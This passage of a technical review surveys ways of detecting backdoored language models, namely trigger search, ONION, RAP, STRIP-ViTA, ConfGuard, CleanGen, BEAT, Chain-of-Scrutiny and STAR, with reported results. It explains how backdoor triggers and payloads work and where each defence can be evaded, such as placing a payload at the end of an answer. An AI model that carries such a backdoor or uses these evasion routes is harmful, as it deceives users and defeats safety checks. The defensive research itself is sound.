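sᵢ = P(x) − P(x without word i)

where P is the perplexity. Suppose that "The film was cf surprisingly good" has a perplexity of 400 and that removing "cf" reduces it to 90. The score of "cf" is then 310. Removing "film" would probably make the sentence stranger and give a negative score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

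Zhang and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews, posts containing hate speech or offensive language, and news articles. They had poisoned 20% of the training data. The table shows the average attack success rate across the three datasets.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 11.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% |
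| Biblical style | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 93.8% |

ONION works on rare-word triggers because each rare word is out of place by itself. In an inserted sentence, every word fits its neighbours, so removing one usually makes the text less fluent. Texts with a stylistic or structural trigger have no extra word to remove. The same should be true of AdvBDGen's paraphrases and of topic triggers, whose words are all part of the user's request.

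The method also deletes unusual words that belong in the text, such as names and technical terms. In these tests, average accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 91.9% to 89.7%. Deleting a director's name often doesn't stop a classifier from judging a film review, but it would cause an error in a translation.

### When the search is easier than the count suggests

The count assumes that only the exact trigger works. Li and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by planting the trigger "BadMagic" in Llama-2-7B-Chat to make it answer harmful requests. The full trigger worked on 35 of 50 test requests, "BadMag" on 33, and the last three letters, "gic", on 16. In a Qwen2.5 model, the numbers were 25, 19 and 3. If fragments can activate a backdoor, a defender could start by trying single tokens, which would take 50 seconds per test request at the speed assumed above.

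Li and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the trigger is not unique and that its exact form hardly matters. All the alternative words they tried are pieces of the planted trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words work. Their comparison also doesn't include the same requests with no trigger. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals in general, so some of the 16 successes with "gic" may have nothing to do with "gic". With the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the letters "AI" alone worked on 21 of 50 requests in the Llama model, which may be a sign of the same problem.

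The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 33 of 50 requests when placed at the start of the prompt but only 9 when placed at the end, though they describe the trigger's position as having little effect. A search that always put candidate triggers at the end could easily miss this one.

BadLLM-TG, from March 2026, starts its search for a trigger from the poisoned training data. It first trains a classifier on the data and selects the examples on which the classifier's confidence changes most early in training, because poisoned examples tend to show such changes. The most common label among them is probably the target label. A large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then reads examples with that label and proposes a pattern that might be the trigger. It adds the pattern to texts with other labels, checks how strongly the classifier now favours the target label, and revises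 its proposal. In one case, it picked out the abbreviation "cf" on its first attempt and confirmed it by the third.

The large model proposes a description instead of a string, so the same procedure can find a style or a sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier on texts containing the recovered pattern, with the correct labels. The average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a larger drop than the 76.2% in their abstract. The remaining rate was 4.9% for inserted sentences, 14.5% for rare words and about 19% for style and structure. Retraining sometimes harmed the classifier. On film reviews with a structural trigger, it cut clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. The main limitation is that the defender must have the poisoned dataset. One example in five contained the trigger, so searching the dataset is much easier than searching 10¹⁴ possible strings.

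A defender who has only the model may be able to extract some of its training data. The Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026, relies on models memorising their poisoned examples. As Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, the scanner samples text from the model without a prompt to try to recover some of those examples. It then looks for characteristic patterns in the output probabilities and in the attention heads, the parts of the model that control how tokens influence one another. It can find working triggers even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or the payload beforehand. The defender needs to run the model but doesn't have to train anything.

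Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) use a simpler method, output-to-input loops. They send the model an ordinary prompt such as "Can you help me?", then send each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift towards whatever the model was fine-tuned on. In one chain, a backdoored model first generated a question about what the user needed, later a question about what kind of data they were working with, then a request to share the data, and at the sixth step the payload.

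The experiment used 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loops produced a payload from 23 of the 120 combinations, whereas sending the same prompt ten times produced one from only a single combination. The loops succeeded at least once on five of the six models. On clean versions of the models, they raised two false alarms in 120 combinations, one of them because a model mentioned surveillance cameras in a list of uses for AI.

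A low success rate per prompt can be enough, because the defender needs only one success. If the chains are independent and prompt j succeeds with probability πⱼ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ). With 20 prompts and the average rate of 19.2%, that chance is nearly 99%. But the rate varies widely between models. The loops succeeded from ten prompts on Qwen-3, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If the true rate is one in 20, as the results for Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 suggest, a new set of 20 prompts would miss the backdoor about 36% of the time.

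The test also favoured the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so drifting towards that data also meant approaching the triggers. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", which a conversation might reach naturally, unlike "cf". The payloads were explicit labels for types of attack, which Hasan and Hossain could detect by keyword.

### A trigger that free generation did not reveal

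In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tried unprompted sampling on their Harry Potter backdoor. They drew 512 texts of 30 tokens each and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to label those that concerned Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with any fictional franchise. Claude found one, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

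This tests only the scanner's sampling step, on a single backdoor, and a larger sample might have done better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on memorisation. Only about 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with the 80% that Hasan and Hossain used. And because the trigger is an attitude to a topic, the model could learn it without memorising any particular sentence.

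Haselhorst and colleagues' own method ranked the question about the book second among the 512 texts in the sample. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then ranks texts by how much the two models differ. The models should agree on ordinary text and differ where the suspect does something that the ordinary prompts didn't reveal. The texts ranked just above and below the question were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a defender would still have had to work out which one mattered.

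They also tried the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. On the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though these prompts don't activate the backdoor. So when a trigger is defined by meaning, prompts close to it can stand out from unrelated ones, and the defender can use them to narrow the search. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a search through arbitrary text. The method also helps little when the trigger is a meaningless string. On two models that stopped refusing requests when a prompt ended in a memorised string, it ranked harmful requests near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals, but the method could not recover the string.

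### What this leaves for run time

Apart from ONION, these methods mostly run before a model is deployed, and they need things a run-time defender may not have. The methods of Li et al. and Haselhorst et al. need access to the model's weights or internal states, and that of Zhang et al. needs the poisoned data. Hasan and Hossain's method needs only queries, but the defender has to know what a payload looks like. A model may still have a backdoor if a search finds nothing, as Gemma-3 did. When a search does find a trigger, the defender can block that string at run time, but fragments and paraphrases of it may still get through.

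A run-time defender can skip the search for triggers and judge each request as it arrives, as STRIP does for images. A rare word may stand out in the input, but a Biblical style or an enthusiastic remark about Harry Potter doesn't, and a service that rejected every such message would turn away many legitimate users. For triggers like these, the defender has to examine the model's internal states or the text it produces.

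## Why do tests built for class labels fail on generated text?

Defenders can check a text model's output without knowing the trigger if the output is a label. Two defences, STRIP-ViTA and RAP, do this by altering the input. STRIP-ViTA then measures the spread of the predicted labels, and RAP measures the change in one label's probability. A model that writes a paragraph doesn't output labels, so a defender has to measure something else.

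### Measuring the spread of labels

STRIP-ViTA extends STRIP's test of blended images to text and audio. Averaging two sentences makes no sense, so Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, replaced words instead. The defence makes 100 copies of each incoming text and overwrites a random 70% of the words in each copy with the most characteristic words of another text from a clean set. The model classifies every copy, and the defence averages the entropy of its label probabilities. If the trigger survives, the model still gives the target label a high probability, so the average entropy is low.

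Gao and colleagues tested this on film reviews with two labels and on consumer complaints with ten. At a false alarm rate of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed 2.05% of the triggered reviews and either 3.50% or 0.15% of the triggered complaints, depending on the type of network. These figures average 1.9%, although the abstract gives 1.1%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the misses rose to 7.10% for the reviews, and to 19.6% and 6.10% for the complaints. The film review result also relied on the labels in a second way, because the defence took its replacement words only from reviews with the opposite label. Without that step, it missed 10.3% instead of 2.05%.

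These triggers were unusually easy to preserve because the reviews had seven trigger words and the complaints had ten. When the defence overwrites 70% of the words, a single trigger word survives in 30% of the copies, but at least one of seven survives in 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested the defence in *RAP* against attacks that insert only one word or one sentence. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the defence missed between 1% and 88% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset and the attack.

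### Measuring the fall in one label's probability

RAP ("robustness-aware perturbation") needs only one altered copy of the input. It relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the text. In one of Yang and colleagues' sentiment models, adding "cf" to a string of random words produced the label "positive" 99.56% of the time. If a trigger is that strong, adding one more word should make little difference to the output.

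The defender first picks a label to protect, such as "not spam" in an email filter, because an attacker is likely to target it. They then take a rare word r and adjust its embedding, leaving the rest of the model alone, until adding r to clean texts with that label lowers the label's probability by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.1. At run time, whenever the model gives a text x the protected label y, the defence adds r, runs the model again and calculates

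δ = p(y | x) − p(y | r + x)

Suppose the probability of "not spam" falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for a clean email and from 0.99 to 0.98 for a triggered one, so δ is 0.20 and 0.01 respectively. The defence flags the triggered email because its δ is below a threshold set from clean texts.

At a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts on three sets of reviews. On two sets of toxic comments it missed less than 0.2%, except for one attack, where it missed 9.67%. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about RAP could train the model to be just as insensitive to extra words in clean texts, which would remove the difference that RAP measures. They left that attack to future work.

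### Applying both tests to a paragraph

STRIP-ViTA calculates entropy by summing over all possible labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ possible answers of 500 tokens, too many to sum over. A defender could instead estimate the entropy by generating answers to 100 altered copies of the input and counting how often each answer occurs. If all 100 answers are identical, the estimate is 0 bits. If they all differ in wording, it is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, even if they all mean the same thing.

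Measuring how much the outputs vary would catch a fixed payload, such as a translator's single malicious sentence, but not one that changes with the request, because 100 harmful answers in different words look just as varied as 100 harmless ones. The entropy of a language model's next-token prediction only measures how many ways the sentence could continue, so it is low after "Thank you very" with or without a trigger.

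RAP's formula needs a label y to protect. The defender could use the model's answer as y and measure how much its probability falls when r is added to the prompt. This would take fairly little compute, because a model can calculate the probability of an existing answer in one pass. But a clean answer's probability doesn't always fall. "Paris" remains the probable answer to a question about the capital of France after almost any extra word, so RAP would treat the question as triggered. The defender also couldn't tune r in the usual way, because that requires many clean texts with the same label.

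### Can another score replace the label?

Pathmanathan and colleagues considered using RAP against their own paraphrase backdoor, which makes a model give harmful answers, but rejected it because answers have no class labels. They also considered a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score how good an answer is. They argue that this is impractical because if a reward model could judge answers perfectly, developers would train language models with it and stop collecting human preferences.

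The argument sets the standard too high. A detector needs a score that is usually right, and the researchers' own experiments suggest that a reward model can provide one. They counted an attack as successful if

R(a) − R(b) ≥ μ + σ

where R is the reward model's score, a is the answer to the original prompt and b is the answer to the triggered one. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the same comparison on an unpoisoned model. When they poisoned 3% of the training data, this rule gave a success rate of 46%, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4 when it rated the answers. Across eight comparisons, the two rates never differed by more than six percentage points.

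Still, two judges can both call 46% of answers harmful while disagreeing about which ones, and a run-time defender has to decide about each answer. The rule also requires an answer to the same prompt without the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. And if the defender trusts the reward model, RAP's second run adds little, because the defender can block a harmful answer without testing how the model arrived at it. RAP needs that test for film reviews because "positive" is a legitimate label. With generated text, the reward model works as a filter for harmful content, and it would probably pass a translation with an advertisement inserted.

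A similarity score depends less on the kind of payload. The defender could generate answers to several altered copies of the input, embed the answers and average the cosine similarity between them. A high average would suggest that the answers hardly depend on the input. Unlike counting identical answers, this would detect a payload that the model rewords each time. But a clean model that declines to give medical advice will decline most altered versions of the request in much the same way, so it will look backdoored. Harmful answers that follow the topic of each request will vary about as much as good answers, so the score will miss them.

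### The payload could be anything

Researchers who measure backdoor attacks know which outputs to look for because they planted the backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack on question answering as successful if the output matches a prepared answer or comes from within the trigger sentence. For open-ended text, researchers count the replies that contain toxic language. A defender can't use either definition without guessing the attacker's aim.

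*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a scanner, designed for classifiers, that inspects models before deployment. For each pair of labels, the scanner alters some of the model's weights until the model assigns the second label to a few texts that have the first. It then checks whether the same alteration also changes the label of other texts. This tends to happen in a backdoored model because the alteration activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger.

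CLIBE scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. The researchers then tested these three with triggered texts of known types. One model, a toxicity classifier downloaded more than 190,000 times in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts of one type, while the other two made few mistakes. The researchers could check the flagged models this way because a wrong label is easy to recognise.

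To extend CLIBE to models that write text, Zeng and colleagues assumed that the payload is toxic language and replaced the target label with a toxicity detector's score. On five sets of small models (up to 1.3 billion parameters), the scanner found between 80% and 100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. All of these backdoors produced toxic text, but the paper also lists wrong answers to arithmetic problems, malicious actions by agents and insecure code as possible payloads, and a toxicity detector is not designed to detect any of these.

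### One question can have several right answers

Suppose a chatbot answers "What is your name?" with "David" and "What are you called?" with "John". The questions mean the same thing, and both answers are acceptable because the model learned from conversations between people with many different names. This is a one-to-many task, in which one input has several correct outputs that differ in meaning.

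The example is a problem for any defence that rephrases the input and treats a changed answer as a sign of a trigger. If a clean chatbot picks among ten names with equal probability, two replies differ 90% of the time, so the defence would flag 90% of clean conversations. Comparing embeddings doesn't help, because they can show that "I'm David" and "My name is David" mean nearly the same, but David and John are different answers. STRIP-ViTA instead treats an unchanged answer as suspicious, which fails when a question has only one right answer.

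The problem is smaller in translation than in dialogue, where two good replies to the same remark may share no words. A source sentence fixes most of the meaning of its translation, so two good translations usually share many words. Sun and colleagues propose measuring how well the output predicts the input, which avoids comparing outputs with each other.

### The same prompt can give different answers

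A classifier normally returns the same probabilities for the same text. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so a clean model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Even if the most probable token has a 99% chance at every step, the chance of picking it 500 times in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. One different token early on can also change everything that follows.

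If the answer changes after a defender alters the prompt, the alteration may therefore not be the cause. Pathmanathan and colleagues set their cutoff at μ + σ to allow for a similar problem, since answers from an unpoisoned model also received different scores. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about 16% of clean comparisons would exceed the cutoff by chance. That rate may be tolerable when estimating a success rate over 512 prompts, but it would produce far too many false alarms in a service.

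The defender can reduce the noise by averaging several comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, averaging six would lower the false alarm rate at the same cutoff from 16% to about 0.7%. The defender can instead remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. But then they are no longer testing the answer the user receives, and they may miss a backdoor that fires on only some attempts.

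### Repeated answers are expensive

A classifier processes a text in one pass, while a language model needs roughly one pass for every token it writes. Suppose a defender compares a 500-token answer with equally long answers to 20 perturbed copies of the prompt. The model has to write 21 × 500 = 10,500 tokens instead of 500. At 100 tokens a second, this takes 105 seconds instead of 5 if the model writes the answers one after another.

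Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. The user also can't see any of the answer until it is complete, because the defender can only compare finished answers. If the defender generates six answers for each perturbed copy to average out the randomness, the extra text grows from 10,000 tokens to 60,000. STRIP-ViTA's 100 copies, with one answer each, would generate 50,000 extra tokens.

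Using fewer copies reduces the computation required. Yang and colleagues designed RAP partly to avoid STRIP's many runs, and a single altered copy would only double the computation needed for generation. The defender could also generate just the first 25 tokens of each of the 20 answers, which adds 500 tokens. An attacker can evade this shortened check by putting the payload at the end, for example as a slogan in the last sentence or an insecure line near the bottom of a program.

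### Where researchers put their effort

Cheng and colleagues' review, first posted in September 2023 and later revised, lists attack and defence papers by the tasks researchers tested them on. The table below shows the number of papers for five of those tasks. Some papers appear under more than one task.

| Task | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 23 | 20 |
| Toxicity detection | 28 | 14 |
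| Question answering | 10 | 4 |
| Translation | 8 | 1 |
| Summarisation | 5 | 0 |

These numbers describe the field at the time of the review, and Cheng and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. The figure for question answering may also overstate the work on free text, because some datasets are multiple choice, so their answers are effectively labels.

A shortage of attacks on generated text may explain part of the imbalance, but not all of it, because translation had only one defence paper for every eight attack papers, while topic classification had nearly as many defence papers as attack papers. The difficulty of replacing the label probably explains some of the rest.

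## Which run-time defences exist for generative models, and how well do they work?

Generated text has no class label to test, so run-time defences for generative models rely on other checks or change the prompt. ConfGuard measures the model's confidence in each token, and CleanGen compares the suspect model with a second one. BEAT tests whether an input weakens the model's refusals. Chain-of-Scrutiny and STAR examine the model's reasoning, and the defensive demonstrations method adds clean examples to the prompt. Semantic Consensus Decoding and semantic drift detection assess text by its meaning.

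### Token confidence

When a model writes ordinary text, its confidence in the next word varies. After "The capital of France is" it is almost certain of the next word, but after "Paris" it could end the sentence, add a comma or mention the river. When it produces a memorised payload, it stays nearly certain from one token to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this run of near-certain tokens a sequence lock in *ConfGuard*.

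They attribute this to repetition. Suppose an attacker puts the same payload into 10% of 10,000 training examples, and training goes through the data three times. The model then sees the payload 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times. Earlier research had found that a language model was very likely to reproduce a text it had seen 359 times.

As the model writes, ConfGuard counts how many times in a row the most probable token has a probability above 0.99. When the count passes ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor. It needs only the probability of the top token, which many commercial services provide, and doesn't require clean examples or a second model. It also adds almost no delay. The average answer from a Llama model took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 without.

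Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, two of everyday reasoning questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and one of chat (UltraChat). The five kinds of trigger were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that ConfGuard caught, followed by its false alarm rate, averaged over the five triggers.

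| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The false alarm rate ranged from 0.08% to 27.6% across individual models. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or something like it, which would make its clean answers unusually confident.

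The five attacks differ only in their triggers. The payload is always a fixed sentence, usually a command that downloads and runs a script, and the catch rate covers only cases where the model wrote the whole sentence. A payload of ten tokens or fewer can't push the counter past ten by itself. ConfGuard would probably also miss a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model's answer differs for each request and has the usual points where several next words are plausible.

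The main tests also used a high poisoning rate. A rate of 0.2% was enough to plant a slogan in a translation model, and at that rate the calculation above gives 60 appearances of the payload instead of 3,000. A larger dataset would raise that number, but an attacker who repeats the payload less often may get a weaker lock.

False alarms could be more common in practice, because the tested models wrote at most 50 tokens per answer. A longer answer gives the counter more chances to reach eleven, particularly if it quotes the user or contains standard lines of code. If every 50 tokens of chat carried an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a clean 500-token answer would trigger one about 40% of the time.

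### A second model

High confidence can have an innocent cause, such as grammar or a familiar phrase. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, therefore compare the suspect model with a reference model. If both models are confident about a token, it is probably ordinary. If only the suspect model is confident, the token may belong to a payload. The suspicion score of token xₜ is

sₜ = P(xₜ | earlier text) / P_ref(xₜ | earlier text)

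where P is the suspect model's probability, P_ref is the reference model's, and the earlier text includes the prompt. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model write one in its place. The suspect model then continues from there.

To save time, the suspect model writes four tokens, and the reference model then checks them together. Suppose a user asks what to have for lunch, and a backdoor makes the suspect model recommend a restaurant chain called Zesto. The probabilities in this table are invented.

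| Token | Suspect model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| try | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Zesto | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |
| burger | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

CleanGen keeps "try a" and discards "Zesto". It also discards "burger", despite its low score, because the suspect model generated it after "Zesto". The reference model then generates the third token, perhaps "salad", and the suspect model continues from "try a salad".

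No probability exceeds 1, so a score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. If the reference model had given "Zesto" a probability of 0.06, the token would have passed, whatever probability the suspect model gave it. A payload made of words that any model might generate could therefore pass.

In tests on three chat models of 7 billion parameters, this weakness didn't show. The table gives the attack success rates for five backdoors.

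| Payload | No defence | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a chosen sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| Inserted line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Answers that favour a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, single question | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answers, longer conversation | 65% | 2% |

Most of these payloads have no fixed wording, so the evidence for CleanGen covers a wider range of payloads than the evidence for ConfGuard. CleanGen also did little harm to ordinary answers. No model lost more than 0.04 points on MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness out of ten. Pruning and fine-tuning the models reduced every attack's success rate to 12% or less, but lowered MT-Bench scores by between 0.9 and 2.3 points.

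The delay depends on how many tokens the suspect model writes before each check. Let k be that number and q the chance that CleanGen replaces any given token. Each round takes k passes through the suspect model and one through the reference model, and yields (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/q usable tokens on average. If both models take the same time per pass, generation takes

(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

times as long as usual. Li, Xu and colleagues measured q at 0.089. The formula then gives 2 for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.21 for k = 20. Checking every token wastes time on the reference model, while checking rarely wastes tokens that the suspect model has to write again. The measured averages were somewhat lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, with the minimum at k = 4 as the formula predicts.

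CleanGen needs token probabilities from both the suspect model and a reference model, and the ability to replace a token in the middle of an answer. A customer of an online service usually doesn't have this access. Both models must also divide text into tokens in the same way. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one. Li, Xu and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning an open base model on 2,000 public examples.

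The reference model can have a backdoor itself, as long as a different attacker planted it. When Li, Xu and colleagues used backdoored reference models, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. If both models have the same backdoor, they will both assign the payload a high probability and the score will stay low.

Wang and colleagues compared CleanGen with ConfGuard and got less favourable results for CleanGen. They flagged an input if CleanGen's answer differed too much in meaning from the model's normal answer. On the Llama model, this caught 94% of triggered SIQA inputs with 16% false alarms, and 80% of triggered CommonsenseQA inputs with 54% false alarms.

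This test puts CleanGen at a disadvantage because CleanGen is designed to repair answers, not raise alarms. If it replaces one good answer with another, the change counts as a false alarm even though the user loses nothing. Generation took 2.42 times as long as normal, but the test needed both the normal answer and CleanGen's. If the timing covers both, CleanGen alone took about 1.42 times as long as normal, close to the original measurement.

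Counting replacements wouldn't be a good way to detect a triggered backdoor either. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to clean requests. With the code backdoor, it replaced an even smaller share when the trigger was present, because the payload was one short line in a longer program.

### The response to a harmful probe

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no fixed payload, but it consistently stops the model from refusing. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, base their defence, BEAT, on this effect. They noticed that a trigger in one request can also weaken the model's refusal of another request in the same prompt.

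The defender chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. They send it to the model ten times and keep the first ten words or so of each answer. When a user's input arrives, they attach it to the end of the probe and collect ten more short answers. An ordinary input leaves the refusals mostly unchanged, while one containing the backdoor trigger makes the model comply in many of the answers.

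BEAT measures the change by embedding all 20 answers and pairing those from the first set with those from the second so as to make the total distance as small as possible. With K answers in each set, the score is

D = min over pairings π of (1/K) Σ (1 − cos(uᵢ, v_π(i)))

where uᵢ is the embedding of an answer to the probe alone, and v_π(i) is the embedding of the answer paired with it. Suppose eight of ten refusals turn into compliance, each at a distance of 0.8 from a refusal, and two stay the same. The score is then 8 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.64. BEAT flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

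The defender needs only the text of the answers, not probabilities or weights. They can store the ten answers to the probe on its own, so each new input requires only ten more short answers. These total about 100 tokens, or about 20% extra for a 500-token answer. BEAT uses much less compute than comparing complete answers because a refusal usually shows in the first few words. Samples longer than ten tokens made detection slightly worse because they included the model's reasons for refusing, which vary.

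Yi and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, with single words, phrases and long passages as triggers. They also used five published Llama 2 models whose backdoors came from poisoned preference training. At a false alarm rate of 5%, BEAT detected every triggered input in every test. On the fine-tuned models, two of Sun and colleagues' checks, which delete words or rephrase the input, detected between 26% and 49% of triggered inputs on average.

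Yi and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. BEAT averaged over 99%, and stayed above 99% when they cut the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10. It fell to 93.7% for a trigger based on sentence structure, perhaps because attaching the input to another request disturbs that structure. Averaging over three probes raised it to 96.5%.

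Other researchers have got much worse results with BEAT. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of BEAT on five models with the kind of backdoor it targets. On four, BEAT did no better than chance. On the fifth, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%, whereas flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%.

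One reason is that some of these models had no safety training. Such a model rarely refuses the probe, so a trigger has little refusal to remove. On these models, clean inputs changed the answers to the probe more than triggered ones did. Yi and colleagues did not design BEAT for these conditions, although the 3-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned.

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested BEAT on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The original study by Yi and colleagues included the same model and both sets. The table shows the share of triggered inputs caught at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last two rows are for published backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

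| Backdoor | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22% | 0% |
| Long trigger | 32% | 3% |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned preference training | 100% | 5% |
| Sleeper Agents | 98% | 0% |

BEAT's failure on the new backdoor is not very surprising, because the backdoor's designers meant it to withstand existing defences. The first two rows are more worrying, because Yi and colleagues had caught every triggered input on the same model with a long trigger from the same earlier attack. Differences in how the two teams trained the backdoors or ran the test may explain some of the discrepancy. The large gap between the two columns also suggests that the threshold or the probe doesn't carry over well from one set of requests to another.

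Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested BEAT with longer samples against their own backdoor. With 20-token samples, BEAT still caught nothing. On a model with no backdoor, it now flagged 5% of the triggered AdvBench inputs and 17% of the triggered MaliciousInstruct inputs.

Even if the original results hold, BEAT covers only one kind of payload. If a backdoored translation model inserts a slogan when the input contains "cf", the trigger may not weaken its refusals of harmful requests, so BEAT would detect no change.

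### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut from trigger to answer that skips the reasoning. The model is given a worked example that analyses a question step by step, and is told to answer the user's question in the same way. A judge (GPT-4 in the paper's tests) then compares the reasoning and the new answer with the original answer, which the model gave without the example. The judge flags the input if the two answers differ, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or special rule.

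In one test, the model had to choose what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The backdoor made it choose option C whenever the question contained "cf". The model generated reasoning that the two measurements could help estimate distance (option D) and that size was only one factor in brightness, but then chose the object's size (option C).

The defence needs only text, so a customer of an online service can use it. But every question requires a second, longer answer and a call to the judge.

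Li, Mao and colleagues planted all their backdoors in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. An instruction hidden from the user told the model to answer C when it saw "cf", and gave two examples. This is a different threat from a poisoned model, and might come from a company that adds its own text to users' questions before passing them to a commercial model. Li, Mao and colleagues expect their defence to work on poisoned models too, but left that to future work, partly because small open models may not reason well enough.

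The defence caught 71.5% to 95% of triggered inputs across four sets of multiple-choice questions and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3). The false alarm rate was 3% to 28% on three of the sets and 57% to 77% on the fourth, which consists of algebra problems. Models make many mistakes in algebra, so their two answers often differ even when no trigger is present.

Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that the defender could reduce false alarms by ignoring differences between the two answers and looking only for contradictions within the reasoning. This would also catch fewer triggered inputs, but they argue that the missed ones would be those where the reasoning had led to the right answer anyway.

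An attacker can supply false reasoning along with the false answer. Li, Mao and colleagues tested the defence against BadChain, an attack that does this. The defence caught 67% to 77% of triggered arithmetic problems and 38% to 52% of letter puzzles, with at most 1% false alarms. These answers were free text, but they were short and easy to mark as right or wrong. It is less clear what would count as a contradiction in a poem or a piece of advice.

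STAR is designed for attacks like BadChain. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, start from the observation that false reasoning may read fluently and still be something the model would hardly ever write without the trigger. They let the model answer, then run the finished reasoning through the same model again without the user's input. For each token of reasoning rₜ they calculate

sₜ = log P(rₜ | input, earlier reasoning) − log P(rₜ | earlier reasoning)

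A token with a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.01 without it scores log 90, or about 4.5. One such token proves little, because good reasoning also depends on the question. STAR therefore keeps a running total that grows only if high scores persist:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The constant k allows for the normal influence of the input. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of ordinary text can't lower it enough to hide a later attack. The total stays at zero for the first few tokens, when there is too little earlier reasoning for a reliable comparison. STAR flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The defender needs token probabilities and one extra pass through the model, which took less than half a second.

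Park and colleagues tested STAR on four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning problems and three attacks, all of which put the trigger in the prompt. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, STAR caught at least 98.9% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which they ran for comparison, caught all triggered inputs in one set of arithmetic problems, but as few as 2% in a set of questions that require several facts.

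Against an attack hidden in the system instructions of Qwen3 8B, STAR's score separated triggered from clean arithmetic problems almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.97%. But with STAR's threshold applied, F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 0.61 out of 1. A defender who sets the threshold on one kind of traffic may get many more errors on another.

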